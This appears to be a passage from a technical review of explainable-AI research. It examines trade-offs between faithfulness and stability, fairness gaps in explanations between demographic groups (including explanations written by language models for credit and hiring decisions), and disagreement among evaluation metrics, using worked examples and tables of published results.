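Tadesse and colleagues ran POE on polynomial, periodic and exponential functions, and for most of them it was the only method that covered the whole curve. SmoothGrad often missed it. On a cubic function, more smoothing reduced faithfulness and left stability unchanged. On an exponential function, it could make both worse. Averaging the gradients over normal noise with standard deviation δ shows why:

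| Function | Plain gradient | Smoothed gradient | Effect of more smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | 3x² | 3x² + 3δ² | Less faithful, equally stable |
| eˣ | eˣ | eˣ × e^(δ²/2) | Less faithful, less stable |
| sin x | cos x | cos x × e^(−δ²/2) | Less faithful, more stable |

Smoothing can make explanations less faithful without making them more stable. On the cubic function, it adds the same constant to every explanation, so the differences between them don't change. On the exponential function, it multiplies every explanation by the same factor (1.65 when δ is 1), so the differences grow by that factor too.

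These experiments make the conflict look more severe than it would be in everyday use. Tadesse and colleagues treated every pair of inputs as equally similar, so the instability loss penalises differences between the explanations of distant inputs as heavily as differences between the explanations of neighbouring ones. Only a linear model, whose gradient is constant, can then score perfectly on both losses. A user who only wants near-identical applicants to get near-identical explanations would give up much less faithfulness.

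### Stable explanations of noisy images

Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, offer another way to stabilise any attribution method. Their procedure, MeTFA, explains several noisy copies of an input, ten by default. For each feature, it then discards the extreme scores and averages the rest. Unlike a plain average, the result hardly changes if one copy's explanation is very unusual. MeTFA cut the variation between explanations of noisy images by more than half for RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the prediction changes.

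To measure faithfulness, Gan and colleagues revealed an image's most important pixels first and recorded how quickly the prediction recovered, then subtracted the score that remained as they deleted those pixels first. Higher is better. They also computed a robust version, which applies the same explanation to noisy copies of the image. These are averages over 1,000 images:

| Method | Ordinary score, before and after MeTFA | Robust score, before and after MeTFA |
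|---|---|---|
| ScoreCAM | 0.466 → 0.433 | 0.539 → 0.864 |
| RISE | 0.401 → 0.374 | 0.378 → 0.846 |
| IGOS | 0.236 → 0.277 | 0.251 → 0.281 |

ScoreCAM and RISE lost about 7% on the ordinary score and gained a great deal on the robust one. Gan and colleagues suggest that the original explanations overfit fragile features that matter for the exact image but not for its noisy copies. But if the model uses those features, an explanation that leaves them out is less faithful to that prediction, and the lower ordinary score is correct. The robust score also favours MeTFA somewhat, because both the score and MeTFA's explanations are computed from noisy copies.

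MeTFA lowered ScoreCAM's ordinary faithfulness but made little difference to its stability, which was already high. It made IGOS, which searches for a small decisive region and often picks odd ones, both more stable and more faithful. It did the same for LEMNA, an explainer for text models, when Gan and colleagues used synonyms as the noise. On a set of toxic comments, MeTFA cut LEMNA's variation from 0.180 to 0.089 and improved all three ordinary faithfulness scores.

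### Telling the cases apart

Stability and faithfulness conflict when the model's output changes sharply near the input, or when retraining can swap one feature for another, but not when the explanation is noisier than the model. A developer can check which case applies by widening the smoothing step by step. If stability and faithfulness both improve, the explanation was noisier than the model. Once faithfulness starts to fall, the smoothing has begun to blur real features of the model, and more smoothing will make the explanation more stable but less faithful.

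The faithfulness score in this test should use changes of the size that people will ask about. An applicant who wonders what a 20% rise in income would do needs an explanation that accurately predicts the effect of that rise, and the plain gradient may not be the best choice. For interchangeable features, retraining the model a few times will show whether the top reasons swap places.

A comparison of many explainers can easily include both noisy ones and ones already near the limit. This may partly explain why unfaithfulness and instability were almost uncorrelated in the graph study.

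## Do faithful or stable explainers serve all groups equally well?

An explainer can be faithful or stable on average and still give one group much worse explanations than another. When the average score is nearly perfect, groups of similar size can differ only slightly. A lower average is a poor predictor of the gap between groups, which often depends at least as much on the model and the data as on the explainer.

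### The first measurements

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how often an explainer's simple surrogate model reaches the same decision as the model it imitates, and compared this agreement across groups. They tested LIME and SHAP, which imitate the model for one person at a time, and two *global* surrogates, which imitate it for everyone at once. The global surrogates were a small decision tree and a generalised additive model, which fits a curve for each feature and adds up the results.

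These are the gaps in agreement for LIME, in percentage points:

| Prediction task | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (Adult) | Two, by sex | 2.4 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam (LSAC) | Five, by race | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care (MIMIC) | Two, by sex | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | Two, by race | 0.3 | 2.4 |

LIME's local models are linear, so they can copy a logistic regression almost exactly but not a neural network. The 12.2 for law students is an average over all pairs of racial groups. The worst-served group was 21.4 points below the overall average.

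The worst-served group is sometimes the largest one. On the Adult data with a neural network, the worse-served group scored 6.9 points below the overall average and 20.6 below the other group. Because the average was a third of the way from the worse score to the better one, the worse-served group must have made up two thirds of the people, which in this dataset means men. For the global surrogates, the largest group had the lowest agreement in 7 of 16 combinations of dataset, model and surrogate.

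SHAP had no gap between groups when it used every feature, but this is weak evidence that it serves them equally well. SHAP values add up to the model's output by construction, so the surrogate always reproduces the prediction for the person it explains, even if the values credit the wrong features. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited the number of features in the explanation, SHAP had gaps too.

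Dai and colleagues looked at more properties in the same year. They ran LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and MAPLE (which also fits local surrogates) on data about German borrowers, Portuguese students and US defendants. For each combination of dataset, model, explainer and metric, they split the data randomly five times and tested whether one group's five average scores differed from the other's. Of 162 tests, 30 were significant at the 5% level.

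| Metric | Tests with a significant gap |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness, by adding noise to the unimportant features | 11 of 36 |
| Faithfulness, against a logistic regression's own coefficients | 2 of 18 |
| Sparsity (how many features get a noticeable weight) | 11 of 36 |
| Stability | 5 of 36 |
| Consistency between random seeds | 1 of 36 |

Chance alone would produce about five significant results, far fewer than the 30 found. But none of the 30 would survive a standard (Bonferroni) correction for 162 tests, because the smallest p-value this test can give with five averages per group is 0.008, and the correction requires one below 0.0003. Some of the 30 are also near-duplicates. On a linear model, for example, LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient return almost the same explanation, and all three have the same p-value of 0.032 for faithfulness on the German data.

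A gap between groups on one metric did not reliably predict gaps on the others. Of the 20 combinations of dataset, model and explainer with any significant gap, half had a gap on only one metric. Across six settings, the plain gradient had three significant stability gaps, while SmoothGrad, which is designed to stabilise it, had none. Both had two significant gaps on the noise-based measure of faithfulness. Smoothing may have reduced the stability gaps between groups without reducing the faithfulness gaps.

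OpenXAI then made such comparisons easier to repeat. Agarwal and colleagues point out that Quantus, an earlier library of explanation metrics, had no fairness metrics.

### Why a high average leaves little room

Take a faithfulness score that runs from 0 to 1, and a group that makes up a share $p$ of the people. If this group averages $a$ and everyone else averages $b$, the overall mean is

$$m = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

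To make the gap as large as possible while keeping a high mean, give everyone else a perfect score. With $b = 1$, the equation becomes

$$\text{largest gap} = 1 - a = \frac{1-m}{p}$$

If the two groups are the same size, $p$ is 0.5 and the largest possible gap is $2(1-m)$, as long as the mean $m$ is at least 0.5. A mean of 0.95 then allows a gap of at most 0.10, with one group at 1 and the other at 0.90. If the smaller group is 10% of the people, the same mean allows a gap of up to 0.5, because bad explanations for a small group lower the mean only slightly.

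| Mean score | Largest gap, equal groups | Largest gap, 10% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The last row is as restrictive as the row for 0.95, because the groups also can't differ much if nearly everybody gets a useless explanation. MAPLE comes close to this in the results of Dai and colleagues. For both groups, its explanations often varied more between random seeds than those of the other explainers, yet it had a significant gap between groups in only 1 of its 27 tests, the fewest of any explainer.

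The same reasoning applies to stability. Instability can't fall below zero, so if its mean is $e$ and the smaller group's share is $p$, the gap between the two groups' means can't exceed $e/p$. An explainer with a mean instability of 0.03 has a gap of at most 0.06 between two groups of equal size.

This arithmetic can create a strong correlation between average quality and the gap. Suppose four explainers have mean scores of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 across two equally sized groups, and each has half the largest gap its mean allows. Their gaps are 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, so the rank correlation between mean score and gap is −1. The better explainers have smaller gaps only because their higher means leave less room for a gap.

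Real data show a similar pattern. Balagopalan and colleagues also report a ranking version of fidelity, which measures how well the surrogate's scores separate the people the model puts in one class from those it puts in the other. They give its average and its gap for 24 combinations of dataset, model and explainer. A new calculation from these figures gives a rank correlation of −0.91, and between −0.75 and −0.94 within each dataset. So the more faithful surrogates had smaller gaps. But four of the 24 have a fidelity of 100.0% and a gap of 0.0, which could hardly be otherwise. Among the eight with a fidelity below 95%, the correlation is 0.18. (Ranking fidelity isn't an average over people, so the formula doesn't apply exactly, but a perfect overall score still requires a perfect score in each group.)

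The eight cases show that the −0.91 correlation depends heavily on the surrogates with almost no room for a gap between groups, but they are too few to rule out a relationship. The worst-served group's own score would be more informative than the gap.

### Causes in the data and the model

Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, looked for causes by simulating data with one known problem at a time. They generated 20,000 people in two groups, trained logistic regressions and neural networks, and measured how well LIME's local models agreed with each. The table translates the four problems to the bank:

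| Problem | Example | Largest gap for a neural network (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Small sample | The training data include few applicants from one group | 1.6 |
| Covariate shift | For one group, the training data include only people with high savings | 4.5 |
| Concept shift | Savings go with repayment in one group and with default in the other | 27.6 |
| Omitted variable | The model never sees a feature that affects repayment | 1.6 |

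Concept shift caused by far the largest gaps in faithfulness between groups. A neural network can learn a different pattern for each group, and a linear explanation can't follow the sharp change in the network's output where the patterns meet. For logistic regressions, the gap under concept shift never exceeded 0.55 points, because LIME can copy a linear model for both groups. But as the shift grew, these models' accuracy became more unequal between groups, so they served one group badly even though LIME's explanations were about equally faithful for both.

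Leaving the sensitive attribute out of the model's inputs narrowed the gap between groups in some simulations and widened it in others. In the simulation of covariate shift, group membership affected the outcome only through the other features, so the model didn't need the attribute. With the most severe shift, a network trained with the attribute had a gap of 4.5 points, compared with 0.8 for one trained without it. Under concept shift, the model does need the attribute, and Mhasawade and colleagues found larger gaps when they left it out.

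Collecting more data from the smaller group reduced the gap in some cases but had little effect in others. Raising that group's share of the simulated training data from 5% to 50% left the gap at 0.19 points for networks that didn't see the attribute. On the real Adult data, Mhasawade and colleagues treated men as the disadvantaged group because their incomes were harder to predict. There, the same change reduced the gap for logistic regression from 3.8 to 1.4 points in one version of the model and from 2.1 to 1.1 in the other, but for the neural networks the gap fell by less than a point. Balagopalan and colleagues had also found a small effect on Adult, where training their neural network on equal numbers of men and women reduced LIME's gap from 20.6 to 19.1 points.

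### Gender gaps in explanations of text

In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) studied this question in language models. They applied six explainers to GPT-2 and four BERT-family models on three tasks: identifying the gender in a sentence, deciding whether a sentence expresses a common stereotype, and predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. For the first two tasks, the sentences came in pairs that differed only in gendered words, such as "she" and "he".

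Across 5,040 runs, 72.4% had a statistically significant gender gap. In 54.8% the gap was also at least 0.2 standard deviations, which by convention is a small effect but not a negligible one. The shares below come from adding up the counts that Dhaini and colleagues report for each combination, leaving out 840 runs on models trained from scratch:

| Property and metric | Gender task | Stereotypes | Reoffending |
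|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: comprehensiveness and sufficiency | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Faithfulness: soft versions of both | 98% | 17% | 40% |
| Robustness: sensitivity to small input changes | 91% | 53% | 55% |
| Complexity: concentration on few words (Gini index) | 70% | 68% | 65% |
| Complexity: number of words with a noticeable weight | 49% | 40% | 57% |

The soft versions fade each word in proportion to its importance instead of deleting it. On the stereotype task, this one change in the metric reduced the share of runs with a faithfulness gap from 71% to 17%.

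Every explainer showed gender gaps. The share of runs with a significant gap of at least 0.2 standard deviations ranged from 49% for Integrated Gradients to 60% for a variant that multiplies its scores by the input. For a given model, the explainers often agreed on which gender got better faithfulness scores. Dhaini and colleagues conclude that the direction of these gaps depends more on the model than on the explainer.

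Part of the reason may be the model's default prediction when it has no evidence. Suppose a gender classifier predicts 70% female and 30% male once the gendered word is deleted. If it was certain before the deletion, removing "he" lowers the score of a male sentence by 0.7, while removing "she" lowers the score of a female sentence by only 0.3. Comprehensiveness is then 0.4 higher for male sentences, even though the explainer picked the right word both times. Every explainer that finds the word will have the same gap.

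Dhaini and colleagues also trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on the gender task, where the two genders are perfectly balanced. More than 80% of these runs still had a significant gap, which they take as evidence that the explainers contribute. That may well be true, but the gaps could also come from the models, because balanced training data do not guarantee a 50–50 fallback. Their complexity results are better evidence that explainers contribute. With RoBERTa, the largest model, the four gradient-based methods rarely had complexity gaps on the gender task, while LIME and SHAP almost always did.

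### Explanations written by language models

Few rejected applicants can understand SHAP values, so companies may ask a language model to turn the values into prose. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested whether this step treats groups equally. They had five language models write an explanation of up to 250 words for each of 400 people who had received an unfavourable prediction about credit, employment, school performance or law school.

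A narrative counted as faithful if it gave the right values for the features, the right direction for each of the top three, and the right order of importance. The reference was SHAP, so a narrative could score perfectly while repeating an error in the SHAP values. Van den Bulck and colleagues found 19 significant differences in faithfulness, none of them in the two most faithful language models:

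| Language model | Directions stated correctly | Significant differences in faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 3 |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 11 |

Part of this is arithmetic, because a very high average limits how far groups can differ. On the employment data, which covered 53 women and 47 men, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 99.3% of the directions right. The gap between women and men could therefore be at most about 1.5 percentage points, which is far too small to detect with 100 narratives.

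To find the causes, Van den Bulck and colleagues generated each narrative in three versions. The prompt disclosed the person's real sex, age or other protected attribute, withheld it, or disclosed a false value. They then made five comparisons:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Two groups, real attribute disclosed | Whether there is a gap at all |
| Two groups, attribute withheld | A gap due to the other features |
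| The same people, attribute disclosed or withheld | The effect of disclosure |
| The same people, real or false attribute | The effect of the attribute's value |
| People from different groups with the same attribute displayed | The effect of the other features when the label is the same |

Only 8 of the 19 differences are gaps between two groups under the same conditions. The other 11 come from the last three comparisons.

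In the employment data, having one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini described it as counting against the employee in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because it associates short experience with weakness. This level of experience was more common among employees aged 21 to 30 (69%) than among older ones (16%). As a result, GPT-4o mini gave the right direction for the most important feature in 34% of the younger group's narratives and 67% of the older group's.

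Describing the younger employees as older barely changed accuracy for them, from 34% to 32%. Accuracy was 68% for employees who really were older, against 31% for younger ones with the same false label. GPT-4o mini was therefore making the same mistake about anyone with little experience, most of whom were young, rather than reacting to age itself.

Withholding the protected attributes from the prompt can't fix this kind of error, and it sometimes made the error worse. GPT-4o mini stated 95.6% of women's feature values correctly when the prompt included those attributes, but only 84.2% without them, because it made up more values.

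Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most faithful model, still treated groups differently in other ways. When the prompt disclosed race and gender, it told 38% of non-white law school applicants that these had played no role in the decision, compared with 12% of white applicants. The disclaimer was true but took up space. Non-white applicants' narratives mentioned 14.7% of the less important features when race and gender were disclosed and 28.0% when they were withheld. Only the two most faithful models, and only with race and gender withheld, showed no significant differences between groups on any measure. A sample of 100 people per dataset would miss small differences.

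### Revealing a model's bias

An explainer that serves groups equally well may still fail to reveal that a model discriminates. A 2025 study of hate-speech detection found no clear link between how faithful explainers were and how well they revealed a model's bias.

An explainer can score well on faithfulness without revealing a classifier's bias. Suppose a classifier gives a comment a hate score of 0.9. Deleting an insult lowers the score by 0.6, and deleting the name of a religious group lowers it by 0.1. The second drop shows bias, since naming a religion isn't hateful. Comprehensiveness for the top word is the drop in score when that word is deleted, so any explanation that ranks the insult first gets 0.6, whatever weight it gives to the group's name. Two explainers can therefore tie on this metric when only one of them reveals the bias. An explainer that always gave group names a high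 weight would reveal this classifier's bias, but it would also wrongly suggest bias in unbiased classifiers.

### Does closing a gap cost faithfulness or stability?

Balagopalan and colleagues came closest to testing this. They fitted LIME's local model once, found the altered copies of the input that it got wrong, and fitted it again with more weight on those copies. With neural networks, the gap shrank on three of the four datasets, but only the improvement on Adult was significant, and only at the 10% level. For the decision trees, they trained the surrogate on equal numbers of examples from each group. That didn't reliably help, and it substantially increased the gap for the logistic regression on intensive-care data.

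Neither change significantly affected overall fidelity. Balagopalan and colleagues still suspect that narrowing the gap is likely to lower overall fidelity, by analogy with the trade-off between fairness and accuracy in prediction. Their experiment can't settle this because it closed only a small part of most gaps, so it doesn't show how closing the rest would affect fidelity. It also didn't measure stability.

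A trade-off is easiest to see when everyone gets the same explanation. Suppose the bank's model decides by income for 90% of its customers and by savings for the other 10%, and a global explanation may name only one feature. Naming income is right for 90% of people, with a gap of 1 between the groups. The only way to close the gap is to name each feature half of the time, which lowers the average from 0.9 to 0.5. A local explainer can name the right feature for every customer, giving an average of 1 and no gap. It faces a trade-off only through choices that apply to everyone, such as the width of the smoothing or the number of features shown. Dai and colleagues warn that if a model uses more features for one group, requiring equally short explanations for both groups could make the explanations less faithful.

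Changing the model can also shrink a gap. When Balagopalan and colleagues retrained the neural network for law students to reduce its bias, the decision tree's gap in agreement fell from 7.4 points to 0.8. But the new network was much worse at predicting who would pass the bar exam. Its ranking score was 62%, down from 83%, where 50% is chance. Some of that drop may be because only the original network was trained on equal numbers of passes and fails.

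Among the language models, those with more faithful explanations also had smaller gaps between groups, but they cost more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 25 times as much per word of output as GPT-4o mini.

None of these studies varied the size of the gap step by step while measuring both faithfulness and stability, so they don't establish whether the best available explainers face a trade-off among fairness, faithfulness and stability. Such an experiment should also track each group's score, since the gap can close when the better-served group's explanations get worse. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest maximising the fidelity of the worst-served group instead.

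Their simulation of a law school admissions officer supports that choice. When the model is right, the simulated officer decides correctly 92.8% of the time with a good explanation and 90% with a poor one. When the model is wrong, the figures are 65% and 68%, because poor explanations are assumed to make the officer more suspicious. The figures for good explanations come from an experiment with beer reviews, and those for poor explanations are assumptions. If the model is right 90% of the time, a good explanation raises the officer's accuracy from 87.8% to 90.0%, whatever explanations other applicants receive. Making the better-served group's explanations worse would close the gap, but it would cause more wrong decisions about that group without preventing any about the other.

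## Do different metrics of the same property agree?

Metrics of the same property often disagree, and the choice of metric can even reverse the correlation between two properties. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) ranks up to 17 explainers with 20 metrics on images, 3D medical scans and point clouds (sets of points that trace a shape in space). The faithfulness metrics in its benchmark, LATEC, include insertion and ROAD. Insertion reveals pixels step by step in a blurred copy of the image and tracks how the prediction changes. ROAD removes the most important pixels first, fills the holes with noisy values estimated from the surrounding pixels, and records how often the model is still right. The stability metrics include the local Lipschitz estimate, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input, and relative input stability,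 which uses proportional changes.

These are new calculations from the published image rankings. A positive value means that the more faithful explainers tend to be the more stable ones:

| Faithfulness metric | Correlation with the local Lipschitz estimate | Correlation with relative input stability |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| ROAD | −0.56 | 0.61 |

With 17 explainers, a correlation has to reach about ±0.49 to be significant at the 5% level. Researchers who measured faithfulness with ROAD and stability with the local Lipschitz estimate would therefore conclude that faithful explainers are unstable. If they used relative input stability instead, they would conclude from the same explanations that faithful explainers are stable. Much of the −0.56 correlation between ROAD and the local Lipschitz estimate comes from six explainers that highlight broad regions of an image. They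 take the top six places on ROAD, but none ranks above eighth on the local Lipschitz estimate.

### A proof with four features

Part of the disagreement is built into the definitions. Shanklin and colleagues proved that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four features, each either present or absent. With all four present the score is 20. Deleting feature 1 lowers it by 12, deleting feature 2 by 3, feature 3 by 2 and feature 4 by 1. Only four other scores matter:

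| Features left in | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |

Explanation A gives the four features the attributions 12, 3, 2 and 1. Explanation B gives them 2, 1, 4 and 3.

Infidelity is the mean squared difference between each attribution and the actual drop in the model's output when that feature is removed, so lower is better. A's attributions match every drop exactly, so its infidelity is 0. B's are off by 10, 2, 2 and 2, so its infidelity is (100 + 4 + 4 + 4)/4 = 28.

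Sufficiency is how far the score falls when we keep only the two features with the highest attributions. For A, these are features 1 and 2, and the score falls from 20 to 1, a sufficiency of 19. For B, they are features 3 and 4, and the score falls to 6, a sufficiency of 14. Lower is better, so B scores better on this metric.

Comprehensiveness measures the drop after deleting the top two features instead. Deleting A's top two leaves features 3 and 4 and gives a drop of 14, while deleting B's leaves features 1 and 2 and gives a drop of 19. A larger drop is better, so B scores better again.

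A third explanation, C, separates sufficiency from comprehensiveness:

| Explanation | Attributions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |
| C | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |

A different explanation scores best on each metric. The model isn't especially unusual, since adding a feature never lowers its score. The metrics disagree because features 3 and 4 can substitute for each other. Removing one of them lowers the score by 1 or 2 points, while removing both lowers it by 19. Infidelity doesn't reflect this here because the evaluator tested only single deletions. If we add the joint deletion of features 3 and 4 as a fifth test, the predicted drop is 3 for A and 7 for B, both far below the actual 19, and both explanations have an infidelity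 of 51.2.

Without such interactions, sufficiency and comprehensiveness could not disagree at all. If every feature makes a separate contribution to the score, and $T$ is the sum of all the contributions, then deleting the chosen features and deleting the others must together remove all of $T$:

$$\text{sufficiency} = T - \text{comprehensiveness}$$

The explanation with the highest comprehensiveness then always has the lowest sufficiency. Infidelity could still differ from both, because it also depends on the size of the attributions.

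### Choosing a metric by its purpose

A list of important features can be read as a claim that the prediction depends on them, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they are enough to support the prediction, which sufficiency tests. An attribution can also be read as a forecast of what happens when features change. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the explanation's use has to determine which reading is right, because nothing in the explanation itself does. They therefore don't conclude that two of the three metrics are wrong.

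They rewrite eight faithfulness metrics in a common form that exposes three choices: which altered inputs to try, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Evaluators should justify each choice by the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

Their test case is the notice that a US creditor must send after refusing credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons for refusal. It groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and calculates the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile. It then uses Shapley values to divide this difference among the factors, and the notice names those with the largest shares.

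A reference profile near the approval threshold suits this setting because a notice explains why the bank refused an application instead of approving it. The official interpretation of the rules also lists comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score as one acceptable method. The procedure allows such a reference, but its illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor.

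Interactions between factors are harder to handle. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The Shapley value assigns 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice limited to two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

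Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor appears to contribute to it. Shanklin and colleagues leave this choice open. Knowing the purpose can rule out some metrics but may still leave more than one.

### How much metrics agree in practice

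A proof that rankings can reverse doesn't show how often they do. The most recent large comparison, *DocXEval*, is more encouraging. It applied 13 explainers to four document-reading models on eight datasets and scored the explanations with 17 metrics, nine of them for faithfulness. Five of the nine correlated strongly with one another, including sufficiency and faithfulness correlation, which measures how well the attributions of removed features track the change in output. A sixth, Sensitivity-N, correlated moderately with other faithfulness metrics, at about 0.5 to 0.65.

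Infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with any of the other metrics, but their scores varied little. Monotonicity is a pass-or-fail test of whether the output changes steadily as features change in order of importance. A single small deviation fails it, so explainers scored 0 most of the time. Infidelity gave almost identical scores to every explainer except the two based on attention. The lack of correlation is therefore not evidence that infidelity and monotonicity measure a separate aspect of faithfulness.

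The strong correlations are also weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because the five metrics share a technique as well as a property. All five replace features with the same preset values and measure the effect on the output. The correlations are pooled across types of task, though the pattern was much the same within each type.

LATEC has a wider mix of metrics, and they agree less. Klein and colleagues used 11 metrics of faithfulness, six of stability and three of complexity on nine datasets, with three models for each. They tested whether the metrics of one property gave an explainer ranks closer together than random ranks would be. The metrics did so in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, but in only about 27% for Occlusion, Input × Gradient, ScoreCAM and DeepLIFT, when chance alone would give 10%. The amount of disagreement varied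 little with the dataset or type of model.

Metrics may agree most easily about bad explainers. On images, nine of the 11 faithfulness metrics ranked KernelSHAP 13th or lower out of 17 explainers. But an explainer that combines attention with relevance scores came first on three metrics and 16th or 17th on three others.

The stability metrics split into groups. These are again new calculations from the image rankings:

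| | Max-sensitivity | Continuity | Relative input stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.94 | −0.24 | −0.04 |
| Max-sensitivity | | −0.26 | 0.01 |
| Continuity | | | −0.12 |

LATEC's other two stability metrics are variants of relative input stability, and all three correlate with one another above 0.99. So the six metrics produce only three distinct rankings, which are almost unrelated. Integrated Gradients is the most stable of the 17 explainers by the first two metrics, 13th by continuity (which shifts the input along one axis) and 11th by relative input stability. One likely reason is that Integrated Gradients gives most pixels an attribution near zero, where a tiny absolute change is a large proportional one.

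The faithfulness metrics disagree most on point clouds. Pixel flipping, insertion and deletion, which all change a few values at a time in order of importance, correlate with one another at 0.62 to 0.75, but ROAD correlates negatively with all three, at −0.26 to −0.38. The three attention-based explainers rank in the top three on ROAD and in the bottom three on each of the other three metrics.

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) cites two image studies, by Tomsett and colleagues (2020) and Gevaert and colleagues (2022), that found low correlations between metrics, particularly between faithfulness metrics. Agreement looks somewhat higher on tabular data, where the fidelity score from Selbæk and Hammer correlated moderately with two older faithfulness metrics on the same model and data.

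### Why they disagree

**Replacement value.** Painting a black patch over a black background changes nothing, so an explanation that marks the background gets no credit even if the model relies on that area being dark. Filling the same patch with random colours could change the prediction a lot. Hedström and colleagues cite several studies in which changing the replacement value changed the ranking of the explanation methods.

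*DocXEval* tried to choose replacements systematically. It replaced 10% to 80% of the features at random and kept the replacement values that hurt the model's performance least, such as an average image for the visual input. The reasoning was that every replacement removes information, so extra damage probably comes from inputs that look unnatural to the model. That is sensible, but the criterion also favors replacements that fail to remove the information, such as replacing each feature with itself, which would do no damage.

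Deleting hundreds of pixels can make an image so unnatural that the model's output is close to random. ROAD reduces this problem by filling in the deleted pixels. Klein and colleagues found that metrics designed to fix a weakness in older metrics can correlate negatively with them, which is a problem for anyone who averages the two.

Even a single metric can rank two explanations differently depending on how many features the evaluator removes. In the four-feature example, A beats B on comprehensiveness by 12 to 2 if the evaluator removes only the top feature, but loses by 14 to 19 if the evaluator removes the top two. In *DocXEval*, however, removing 20%, 40% or 60% of the features gave very similar rankings on both metrics tested this way.

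Faithfulness metrics may favor explainers that work the way they do. Occlusion covers one region of an image at a time and records the change in the output. The region perturbation metric does nearly the same thing, and in LATEC, Occlusion ranks third of 17 explainers on it. On pixel flipping, insertion and deletion, which work on much finer detail, Occlusion ranks 16th, 12th and 15th. Klein and colleagues attribute the difference to the resemblance between Occlusion and region perturbation. A similar resemblance may also have helped Occlusion in *DocXEval*, where it scored as the most faithful explainer overall, because the metrics used the same feature groups and replacement values as the explainers.

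*DocXEval* and LATEC use the name "sufficiency" for different metrics. *DocXEval* measures it by removing features in order of importance, while LATEC measures the chance that inputs with similar explanations also get the same predicted class. Klein and colleagues warn that the LATEC metric works poorly on ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 classes, because a sample of 50 or 100 images rarely contains several from the same class.

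### Testing the metrics themselves

Two metrics that disagree can't both be checked against the right answer, because nobody has it. Hedström and colleagues test instead whether a metric behaves sensibly when conditions change. Their framework, MetaQuantus, makes two kinds of change to the input or to the model's weights. A minor change leaves the predicted class as it was, and a disruptive change alters it. For the input, a minor change adds noise of at most 0.001 to each pixel, while a disruptive one adds up to 1. MetaQuantus then recomputes the explanations and their scores, and checks four things:

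1. After a minor change, a statistical test should find the scores similar to the old ones.
2. After a disruptive change, the same test should find them different.
3. After a minor change, each explainer should keep its rank.
4. After a disruptive change, the scores should be worse.

Each check gives a number from 0 to 1, and the average is the metric's overall result. Hedström and colleagues ran ten metrics through the framework, two of them for faithfulness. The table below has the results for changes to the input on ImageNet, along with a dummy metric that they built to return the same scores whatever happens:

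| Check | Faithfulness correlation | Pixel flipping | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar scores after a minor change | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1 |
| Different scores after disruption | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Same ranks after a minor change | 0.34 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Worse scores after disruption | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.47** | **0.62** | **0.50** |

Faithfulness correlation ranks explainers about as consistently as a metric that assigns ranks at random. With three explainers, a random metric would repeat its ranks a third of the time, and faithfulness correlation repeated its own 34% of the time after noise far too faint to see. On MNIST's handwritten digits, with six explainers and a chance level of 17%, faithfulness correlation repeated its ranks 19% of the time and pixel flipping about 30%. The two stability metrics kept the same ranks in more than 90% of cases on ImageNet after minor changes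 to the input.

These percentages describe rankings on single images. Averages over many images are much steadier, so a benchmark can still get a consistent ranking from a noisy metric. Both faithfulness metrics also filled the removed pixels with random values here, which may explain some of the instability. The 0.52 in the first row is a reasonable score, because the p-values from the statistical test average about 0.5 when the noise has no systematic effect. Only a metric whose scores hardly move can approach 1.

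The two checks for disruption rest on the questionable assumption that faithfulness scores should fall when a model's weights are scrambled. The scrambled model makes bad predictions, but an explainer could still describe them perfectly, and a good faithfulness metric should then give it a high score. A low result on these checks therefore doesn't always mean the metric is flawed.

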